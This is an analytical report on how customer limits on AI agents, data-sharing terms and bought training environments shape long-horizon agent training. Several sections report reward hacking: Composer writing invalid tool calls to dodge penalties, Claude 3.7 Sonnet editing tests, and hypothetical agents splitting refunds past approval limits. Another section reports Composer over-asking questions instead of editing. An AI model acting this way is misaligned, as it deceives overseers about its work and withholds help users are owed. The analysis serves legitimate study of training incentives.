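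Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, described how innovation in a technology that many industries share can be "too little, too late". Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Such a technology becomes more useful as each industry invents ways of applying it, and those inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology. An industry that works out how to use it well therefore helps all the others, but has little reason to take their benefit into account.

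Agents seem to fit this description. Suppose hospitals develop a good way of checking eight hours of an agent's work in ten minutes. They can then raise their caps, which makes long-horizon training more profitable, and law firms get a better model without doing anything. A hospital deciding whether to pay for such a checking system will consider only its own savings. Caution can therefore slow training even if nobody objects to autonomous agents, because each industry waits for a better model while the developer waits for more customers who could use one.

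### When a wrapper replaces training and when it adds to its value

A sandbox can make some training less valuable by limiting the damage from mistakes. If an agent does 100 units of damage in 2 of every 100 runs, training that halves this rate prevents an average of 1 unit of damage per run. In a sandbox that reduces the damage to 5 units each time, the same training prevents only 0.05 units per run, a twentieth as much. The training also makes the sandbox less valuable, reducing the damage it prevents from 1.9 units per run to 0.95. Economists call two things substitutes when having more of one reduces the value of the other. In OpenAI's own safety tests, adding an automatic reviewer similarly helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol much more than it helped Astra.

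The same sandbox that reduces the reward for training an agent to be careful can increase the reward for training it to work on longer tasks. Suppose the fifteen companies in the middle of the earlier example allow only 1 hour because they fear an expensive mistake, but would allow 8 with a sandbox. With the sandbox, each hour from 2 to 8 is worth 20 units instead of 5, so the developer trains the agent for 8-hour tasks instead of 1-hour tasks. The sandbox and this training are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

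An approval gate also limits the damage from mistakes if the person at the gate notices them. But training for long tasks is less useful with a gate than with a sandbox, because the agent still has to wait for an answer. A company that replaces a gate on every command with a sandbox may be just as cautious about damage as before, yet it gives the developer more reason to train for long tasks.

Automatic checks can also make trained restraint more valuable. OpenAI warns that the extra safety checks on Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues, while a task run through the API stops. An interruption seven hours into a task wastes much more work than one after five minutes, so a model that rarely sets off the checks is worth more to customers with long tasks. OpenAI says such monitoring cannot replace alignment,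 and that it wants models to stay within their authorised scope so reliably that the checks don't have to intervene.

A wrapper also protects against only some mistakes, which leaves the rest to training. For example, OpenAI was already training Codex-Max in November 2025 not to undo users' edits. A sandbox can't prevent that mistake, because the edits are inside the user's project, where the agent needs write access to do its job.

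## Which customer behaviour reaches the training data

A developer can train against a mistake only if the developer knows about it. Customers often see the mistake first, when an agent asks to do something it shouldn't and someone refuses. The customer's type of account mostly determines whether the developer can train on that refusal.

### Where a refused request goes

Suppose a programmer at a bank is using Claude Code and refuses when the agent asks to upload a file of test records to an outside server. The refusal normally becomes part of the conversation, because the agent has to be told that its command didn't run. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network and saves a readable transcript on her machine for 30 days by default. Anthropic normally keeps a commercial customer's data for 30 days too, although a bank on the Enterprise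 plan can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing.

The bank may have its own record. OpenAI explains that Codex, for example, can export logs of approvals and of the connections its network filter allowed or blocked. The bank's security team can study these logs, but they aren't used for training.

There may therefore be three copies of the refusal, and under the bank's contract Anthropic can't train on any of them unless the bank agrees. If the programmer had been working at home on a personal Pro plan, with the training setting on, Anthropic could have trained on the whole session and kept it for five years. Its terms permit this use, but they don't show whether a particular session changed the weights or how Anthropic would score a refusal.

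### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may train on

All three developers treat individuals and organisations differently. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. A separate Codex setting covers "full environments", and opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change it. A copy of the environment could be more useful than a transcript because a developer could have a new model attempt the same task there, though OpenAI doesn't say that it does this. OpenAI doesn't train on customers' data from business plans or the API by default. OpenAI's *Your data* says the API rule has applied since 1 March 2023, and that logs kept to detect abuse may still contain prompts and responses.

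The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* ruled out training on Claude Code prompts and code by default. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* then relaxed this by letting people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their data. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic said the data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, so it expected usage to improve capability as well as behaviour. The change did not apply to commercial customers.

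According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data from a shared session include the whole conversation but not the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the chat. Anthropic may therefore see an agent's decision without the document that prompted it.

Whether Google trains on customers' data depends on the product. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows Google to train on consumers' activity while a setting called Keep Activity is on. If the setting is off but the user sends feedback, Google can still use the last 24 hours of chats. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google promises cloud customers that it won't train on their data without permission or instruction. *Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes terms for Google's coding agent, Antigravity.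 Under those terms, Google doesn't collect prompts from people who use the agent through Google Workspace or Google Cloud.

Businesses can choose to share more data, as described in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* and Google's *Data Logging and Sharing*. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude some of the most careful customers from these arrangements.

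| Developer | Individuals, by default | Businesses, by default | What a business can share | Who can't share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training allowed unless they opt out | No training | Feedback, evaluations, fine-tuning data, API inputs and outputs | Customers with zero data retention; Enterprise customers can't share inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | Training allowed if their setting permits it | No training | Claude Code sessions, explicit feedback | For sessions: customers with zero data retention, or who reach Claude through another company's cloud |
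| Google | Training allowed while Keep Activity is on | No training on Cloud or paid API data | Selected API logs, feedback | No group named |

### Why the most restricted customers leave the weakest trace

These terms depend on a customer's contract, not on how tightly the customer limits its agents. A start-up with a business account may let its agents do anything, while a hobbyist may approve every command. But caution about agents and caution about data probably go together, because an organisation that worries about what an agent might send out has similar reasons to worry about what a developer might keep.

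A customer's caution can keep its programmers out of the training data, as it does at Washington State University (WSU). GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opted out. Business and Enterprise plans were exempt. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only on those exempt plans. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must first turn training off and get written approval.

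An invented example shows how much this could distort what a developer sees. Tightly restricted companies run 600 of every 1,000 agent sessions and share 2% of them for training, while everyone else runs 400 and shares half. The developer can train on 12 sessions from the restricted companies and 200 from the rest, so the restricted companies supply less than 6% of the data. If someone refuses a request in 20% of restricted sessions and 5% of the others, the refusal rate is 14% across all sessions but about 6% in the training data. A developer relying on these data would think its agents overstepped less than half as often as they do.

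Individual users do exercise some caution. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new Claude Code users kept manual approval on in most sessions, so ordinary refusals are probably common in the sessions that Anthropic may use. Those sessions lack refusals that come from a bank's rules about customer records or from a hospital's internal systems. Ordinary refusals may also become rarer now that individual plans start in auto mode, which spares users most approvals.

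A session with many approvals can also be more informative than a long unattended one. A person asked to approve actions judges each one separately, whereas someone who returns after three hours judges only the result, and the developer must work out which of several hundred actions caused a failure. By excluding cautious businesses, developers may be losing some of the most detailed judgements their customers make.

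### What developers can learn without those sessions

The API records in Anthropic's study came from customers whose data it doesn't train on by default. Anthropic's planners can therefore learn that safeguards are common even if the sessions never enter a training run. Claude Code also sends Anthropic figures on speed, reliability and patterns of use, without code or file paths. But Anthropic usually leaves this reporting off for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A large company that buys all its software through one of these clouds may therefore be missing from these statistics as well as from the training data.

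A company that wants to influence training can do so better with a private evaluation, a set of test tasks with its own standard of success. The bank could invent some customers and write a test that an agent passes only if it asks before sending their records outside. This would show the developer the rule without revealing any real records. OpenAI plans to use shared data to measure quality and to inform future evaluation and training, and it runs up to seven shared evaluations a week for free. A developer could learn more about the bank's needs from one good test than from thousands of ordinary transcripts. No public count exists of the tests that companies share or of the training tasks that result from them.

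OpenAI also gives some organisations up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models, and up to 10 million on smaller ones, in return for their API traffic. The offer doesn't cover tool use, so it does less to attract data from agents than from simpler programs that only send and receive text.

Anthropic's Development Partner Program covers Claude Code sessions specifically. An administrator enrols the whole organisation, and Anthropic informs every member and may keep the sessions for up to two years. Companies that pay by invoice must first ask their account manager whether they are eligible. The programme gives Anthropic sessions from real work, but only from companies that choose to share them.

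Explicit feedback has the same weakness. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that it may train on material a commercial customer reports, such as through a thumbs-down button. But a bank can switch off feedback from Claude Code, and a user who turns down a bad request and carries on may never think to report it. Anthropic also runs a Trusted Tester Program, whose members explicitly agree to training. Companies with early access to a model can tell the developer what would stop them from deploying it. This could change training before release, but outsiders would rarely hear of it.

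Developers can also make or buy substitutes for customers' data. Anthropic lists licensed datasets and crowd workers among its sources. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists partnerships with third parties and information that its own researchers provide or generate. In principle, a contractor could play a bank employee who refuses to let records leave the bank. GitHub had a more direct substitute in data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub tested training on this data and found that users accepted more of the model's suggestions. Microsoft's staff work in a large organisation with its own security rules, but their habits may be poor evidence of how hospital staff behave.

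Data taken directly from sessions are therefore likely to be biased towards less restricted users, though the bias is weaker in what developers know overall. Developers can learn about cautious companies in several ways, but they have to seek that information out, whereas sessions from individuals arrive every day.

### How Cursor turns usage into rewards

The developers' terms don't explain how a session changes a model's weights. The clearest public account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its Composer model is customized from an open base model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions.

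They begin with a weakness of ordinary agent training, which mostly takes place in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but the person directing the agent is much harder to imitate. This matters for restrictions because the person is the one who approves, refuses and interrupts. If usage data have an advantage over simulated tasks, it should be greatest for tendencies such as when the agent asks the person before acting.

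Cursor's method has five steps:

1. Cursor puts a version of the model, called a checkpoint, into the product and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts what people did into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in response, and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
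5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because Cursor wants each checkpoint to learn from its own behaviour, or from something very close to it. Rewards for an older checkpoint's actions are a less reliable guide to what the current one should change, and Jackson and colleagues expect training on them to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

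Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delays could explain some of the drop in complaints. The increase in surviving edits is also ambiguous, because an agent can raise that rate by avoiding difficult edits.

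Cursor is an application company reporting on its own product, and no outsider has confirmed the results. Because it owns both the model and the editor, it can see whether someone keeps an edit, which a developer that sells a model through an API usually can't. OpenAI and Anthropic also have coding products and could build a similar system, but Cursor's account isn't evidence that they have. Jackson and colleagues don't specify which customers' sessions Cursor uses, so their results can't show whether companies that restrict agents influence Composer.

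The method also works best on short jobs. Most users currently react to an edit within an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours before anyone checks. An eight-hour job can't supply a reward for its final result within a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues are adapting the method to this slower feedback, which they expect to be clearer because the user judges a finished result. For now, if Cursor can use a company's data, the feedback suits the method better when the company keeps its agents on short jobs than when it lets them run all day.

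### Why Composer asked questions and stopped editing

Two flaws in Cursor's rewards show how much depends on the second step. The simpler one involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had written an invalid call. Composer learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

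Because of the other flaw, Composer learned to ask more clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, whether or not the request was unclear. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward if it made a risky edit and the user disliked the result. If it asked a question instead, there was no edit to score.

Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose an edit has a probability p of pleasing the user. A good edit earns G points, a bad one loses L, and a question costs c. The average score for making the edit is pG − (1 − p)L, and the score for asking is −c. Asking scores better when

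p < (L − c) / (G + L).

With G = 1, L = 4 and no penalty for questions, the agent does better by asking whenever the edit has less than an 80% chance of success. With a penalty of 2 points per question, the threshold falls to 40%. The second agent therefore makes many edits that the first would have asked about, even though the user, the task and the agent's ability are the same.

In this example, an agent still makes the edits it is sure of. Composer's behaviour was more extreme. Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward that they don't describe, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the rate of editing fell steeply. A reward that gives nothing for a good edit and deducts points for a bad one would have this effect. With G = 0 and c = 0, the threshold rises to 100%, so asking scores better than any edit that carries a risk.

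Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate of editing. Cursor still wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid unrequested edits, so the fix adjusted Composer's tendency to ask or edit towards a level that Cursor had chosen. How often Composer asked depended on how Cursor scored a question compared with an edit. Jackson and colleagues don't attribute the extra questions to customers demanding more caution, or the correction to customers loosening their permissions.

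Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can cheat a simulated test more easily than real users, because people who need their work done will object. This is true only if their objections affect the reward. The needless questions may well have annoyed Composer's users, but Cursor's staff had to notice the problem and correct it.

The same is true of the programmer's refusal at the bank. If the bank shared her session, a developer could score the refused upload as a bad action, which would teach the agent to stop proposing such uploads. The developer could instead reward the agent for asking first, which would teach it to keep proposing them and wait for an answer. Or the developer could discard the refused action, as Cursor once discarded broken tool calls, and the agent would not be penalized for proposing a forbidden upload.

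## How long-horizon agent training works and what developers buy for it

A developer that can't train on a bank's sessions can train on a simulated bank instead. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated business, a fictional online shop for computer parts that the data company Surge AI built to train and test agents. The agent works in customer support and has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders and processing returns. The shop holds more than 2,500 records, including customers, warranties and company policies. Customers' restrictions on agents could influence a model's weights through simulations like this one, provided the people who build and buy them include those restrictions.

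### From an attempt to a change in the weights

An agent in Surge's shop might have to decide whether a customer can return a graphics card and then reply to her. The shop runs in a container that the training system can copy and reset, so an agent that refunds the wrong order harms nobody.

The training system runs 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Another language model checks the agent's final reply against criteria that experts wrote for that task, such as whether the agent applied the return window correctly. The score is the share of criteria the reply meets. The system then adjusts the agent's weights, copies the new weights to the machines that run the attempts, and continues with other tasks.

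The size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, gives every attempt an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s.

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's mean score, and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 model, but Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expected the largest developers to keep using private variants of an older method. The formula is therefore a guide to how such training works, but OpenAI's or Anthropic's version may differ.

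Rare results change the weights most. For example, an agent might attempt the graphics card task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If seven pass, each pass has an advantage of only +0.38, while the single failure has −2.65.

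If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts the developer paid for. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI around the start of 2026, found that buyers want tasks a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer may replace the task with a harder one.

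Partial scores make more tasks useful for training because a model can learn from the difference between two failed attempts. In Surge's shop, an attempt that meets six of ten criteria scores higher than one that meets four, even though both fail the task as a whole.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in behaviour. Suppose all eight attempts solve the task, but one scores 0.99 because of a tiny penalty for a clumsy command. Its score is less than 0.01 below the mean, yet the division turns this into an advantage of −2.65, the same as for the outright failure above. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained its coding agent, gives this magnification as the reason for leaving the division out. The division could also magnify a small penalty for asking permission too often or too seldom.

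### What long tasks add

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. Even with 64 attempts at the longer task, it has only about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. The model therefore works for a long time and seldom receives a score it can learn from, a problem researchers call sparse reward. At 99% per step, the agent would complete the 100-step task 37% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

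A long attempt also makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit or blame. If an agent makes 200 useful tool calls and then deletes the wrong file, a single low score at the end makes all 201 actions less likely. Useful actions appear more often in successful attempts, so training on many attempts partly corrects this error, but it takes a lot of computation. *EntWorld* (2026), which covers agents that operate business software through its screens, adds rewards for individual steps to limit the build-up of errors. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, note that a correct step can be hard to define and suggest that graders approximate it with written criteria. Scoring steps would also let a developer penalise an unauthorised action when it happens, even if the task succeeds.

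Like OpenAI with Codex-Max, Cursor trains its agent, Composer, to summarise earlier work when a task outgrows the context window. On hard tasks, Composer often does this several times. The final score applies to the summaries as well as the work between them, so Composer becomes less likely to write summaries that lose important information. But the summaries can still lose a user's restrictions. If a user says at the start that the agent must stay out of the payroll folder, training favours summaries that keep this rule only if the grader checks the folder. Otherwise, a summary that omits the rule is shorter and scores just as well.

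Each attempt also takes longer, which slows every round of training. When most attempts finish in an hour and a few take six, expensive chips may sit idle. Developers reduce this idle time by updating the weights while slow attempts are still running. According to Kourabi and Patel, this can double the number of updates in a given time.

These costs make it impractical to have real people approve actions during training, so a developer that wants to include approvals needs software to simulate the approver. Surge's experiment used 1,000 training tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts in total. If every attempt stopped three times for an approval that took someone 30 seconds, the approvals would take 400 hours.

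Long tasks also leave more room for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. Composer did this when it wrote invalid tool calls to escape a penalty. Patel and Kourabi cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which sometimes edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. People who spoke to Barber and Denain had seen models look up the answer in later versions of the same project. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, although models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year.

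Restrictions can create opportunities for reward hacking. If a grader deducts points for every forbidden network connection it detects, training equally rewards an agent that stays offline and one that finds a connection the grader doesn't monitor.

### How a task could include a customer's restriction

Suppose the computer shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. Someone building an environment could include this rule in several ways, and each would teach the agent something different.

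The builder could make the refund tool fail above $500. The agent could then learn to prepare the refund and pass it to a person. But if the grader passes an attempt only when the customer gets her money, only attempts that get around the limit will succeed, perhaps by splitting the refund into two, and training would reinforce that behaviour. Cursor does remove some tools during training to make Composer easier to steer, and it makes others reject imprecise commands. It chose these limits to shape the model's general behaviour and doesn't connect them with restrictions that customers set.

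The builder could instead leave the tool working and deduct points when the agent skips approval. The size of this penalty matters a great deal. In the following example, the agent makes the refund with approval in two of eight attempts, makes it without approval in two, and doesn't make it in the other four. A refund earns 1 point, minus any penalty. The figures are the advantages from the formula above.

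| Penalty for skipping approval | Refund with approval | Refund without approval | No refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 points | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| 1 point | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With a penalty of 0.2, training still makes the agent more likely to skip approval, because an unapproved refund scores well above the group's mean. In this group, training discourages the behaviour only if the penalty exceeds two-thirds of a point. A smaller penalty would be enough later in training, once most attempts earn full marks and the mean is higher. A developer could therefore include a customer's rule in a task and, at least for a while, train the agent to break it.

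A third possibility is to have another model play a manager who approves some refunds and refuses others. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, in which the agent can receive a message halfway through its work asking for a change. An approval decision could arrive in the same way. If the manager never refused, the agent would learn only to send a message before every refund. The builder could also make the manager slow to answer, so that the agent learns to do other useful work while it waits. That skill would make long tasks more practical at a company with many approval gates.

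Finally, the builder could leave the rule out of training and rely on each customer's wrapper to enforce it. The gate would still hold the refund, however the model was trained. But an agent trained without gates might tell the person seeking the refund that her money was on its way before the manager had decided. Cursor trains Composer with the same tools and software as its product because it wants training to resemble real use as closely as possible. If most of a developer's customers use gates, the same reasoning favours putting gates into the training tasks.

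### What developers buy

Most of the early tasks were in mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain found that enterprise workflows had become a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records. One founder of an environment company expected demand for such tasks to "explode" during 2026, because developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Most of these environments are copies of business software or websites, and one researcher complained that many were too buggy to be useful.

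A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though complicated software tasks cost $20,000 in rare cases. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put the cost of a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser on the user's behalf.

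Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment, according to two founders who gave the figure independently. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of sales to Chinese developers, reports that American developers pay a similar premium to keep their training methods confidential. Once a company has built an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing. An environment with realistic approval rules could therefore influence several developers' models, even if only one of them had asked for it. This would happen more slowly if Kourabi and Patel are right that most of the small specialist companies sell under exclusive contracts.

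Developers spend little on tasks compared with what they spend on the computers that run them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computation, more than the task itself usually costs. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

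Later figures are higher but come from weaker sources. Claw Times, relaying press accounts of documents reported on by the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's spending on research computation at roughly $30 billion in 2026. ForkLog says, without a clear source, that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. If these figures are even roughly correct, spending on tasks will grow several-fold but remain much smaller than spending on computation.

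The suppliers' revenue is firmer evidence of growth. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information). By the middle of the year its annualised revenue was $2 billion, though Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what it bills. Much of Mercor's revenue is for experts' judgements, so it overstates the market for training environments. Mercor has been moving towards that market, and in July it bought Deeptune, which builds environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). An executive at Scale AI, a competitor, said that more than half of its training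 work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that develop models. A bank that uses agents therefore affects what Mercor builds mainly when a developer orders a simulation of banking work. Makers of business software may have more direct influence. Barber and Denain think companies such as Shopify and Stripe probably help create tasks when they partner with developers. These companies know how their own products work, but they may not know who can approve what at each customer, since the customer decides that.

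### Why the tasks are getting longer

Training tasks clearly draw on the work companies do, but signs of those companies' caution are harder to find. Barber and Denain heard of growing interest in longer tasks, in both coding and enterprise work, and one founder described agents that would work through several browser tabs and then submit the result. In a cautious company, that last step is the one most likely to need a person's approval. Barber and Denain also heard of interest in training agents to work with users over several exchanges. These could include approvals, though nobody they quote mentions them.

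Enterprise demand seems to determine what the tasks are about, but they seem to be getting longer for another reason. Some of the interviewees sell environments and gain from talk of rising demand, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But the way models learn gives developers a reason to want longer tasks whatever their customers allow. A model stops learning from a task once it passes every time, so developers need harder tasks as models improve, and one way to make a task harder is to join several short ones together. Developers would do this even if every customer stopped its agents after ten steps, as long as they still expected to profit from a more capable model.

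Complicated rules can make tasks harder too. In *World of Workflows* (2026), agents manage a simulated IT system where their actions set off automatic processes they can't see, and they must still follow the system's constraints. In Surge's shop, the best model tested in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the criteria in only 31% of tasks. Newer models have overtaken it, but the result shows that an ordinary support desk could supply tasks hard enough to be useful. A developer looking for tasks that its model fails could therefore buy simulated workplaces with stricter rules as well as longer jobs.

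Mehta and colleagues connect customers' limits to training unusually directly. They start with the short runs in the survey by Pan and colleagues, which they treat as a problem that better training could solve, and suggest that unrealistic training environments are partly to blame for agents' unreliability. In this kind of demand, customers' caution leads to more long-horizon training. However, the paper cites the survey to motivate the research. This doesn't show that Surge built the shop in response to cautious customers, or that any developer bought it for that reason.

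Surge used the shop to train GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its pass rate on 150 tasks it hadn't seen rose from 25% to 37%. Its pass rate also rose from 19% to 26% on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across 32 applications, most of them unrelated to customer support. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9% to 18%, and its average number of turns per task rose from 28 to 33.

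These results make it harder to separate what tasks are about from how long they are. The shop's tasks are about returns and warranties, but training on them seems to have made the model better at long jobs elsewhere. A customer that wants only a careful support agent may therefore unintentionally contribute to longer autonomous work. The evidence comes from a company that sells environments, and it covers one model and one pass through the training tasks. It also lacks a comparison with a simpler environment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the shop's realism and how much from the extra training.

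### Whether purchased environments include approvals

Surge's shop includes company rules. For example, its criteria check whether the agent decided on a refund correctly given the purchase date and the product's condition. But the agent processes returns with its own tool, and Mehta and colleagues don't describe a manager who must approve them first. The grader scores the final reply, so it could also miss a forbidden action that the reply doesn't mention. Scale AI advertises environments whose graders check what changed in the simulated system. Such a grader could catch an unapproved refund if someone wrote a check for it.

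The benchmark in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) is the closest match to a tightly controlled company. It simulates an organisation with 11 agents in six departments. Each role has its own permissions, and one set of tasks involves approval decisions under selected policies. The benchmark leaves out informal habits and much of the ambiguity of real policies, but it shows that researchers can build permissions and approvals into a simulated workplace. There is no sign that a developer has bought it for training.

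No public evidence shows that developers buy environments with approval gates, but they may be doing so unnoticed, since contracts are confidential and often exclusive. Even if they are, they might not copy any particular company's gates, because an agent that had memorised one company's $500 approval limit would be wrong at a company with a $50 limit. A developer would do better to vary the limit between tasks and reward the agent for following whichever one appears in its instructions. The model would then learn to follow rules in general, and no customer's own restriction would be recognisable in the weights.

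Companies that restrict agents may eventually place more of the orders for training tasks. Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies outside AI than from model developers by 2028, according to 茄子. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported that when Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, its co-chief executive said every company would need a way to train and evaluate agents on its own work. A bank that commissioned such tasks could include every approval gate it uses. But it would probably use the tasks to test agents or train its own version, and the shared model would change only if the bank also let the developer have them.

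## Benchmarks and the developers' own research as training targets

A developer that buys training tasks can check whether they improved its model by scoring the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, or by trying it on the developer's own engineering and research. Neither check involves customers' restrictions, such as a bank's approval gates. If these checks guide training, developers could keep preparing agents for longer tasks however tightly customers restrict those agents.

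### How SWE-bench Verified became a target

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding agents for about 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and whether everything that worked before still works. The model passes only if every test succeeds. An older version, SWE-bench, had many faulty problems, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It published the 500 that passed this review in August 2024.

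Developers can easily copy this scoring rule for training. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the programmers' fix, every failing test passes afterwards, and no other test breaks. Fewer than 5% of the changes meet these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks. A related method, SWE-smith, uses a language model to add bugs to working code. Kourabi and Patel think the largest developers probably combine the two approaches, and they report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Training on such tasks prepares a model for the benchmark even if the training data includes none of the benchmark's own problems.

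Suppliers of training data appeal to benchmark scores in their advertising. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers coding tasks that are "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and promotes its data by citing gains on public benchmarks. Some developers can train on a whole dataset and pay only if it improves the metrics they care about. A supplier with such terms has a strong reason to build tasks that raise a measurable score. Because this is a sales page, it shows what Surge thinks developers want but not what any of them bought.

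Developers then publish the scores when they launch a model. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list", and welcomed a set of results that the companies hadn't reported themselves. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed tests can affect research priorities, which implies that scores influence what its researchers work on.

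In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left for legitimate improvement.

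Some models had also been trained on the benchmark's answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The code and the benchmark are both public, and developers train on large amounts of public code, so the training on answers may not have been deliberate.

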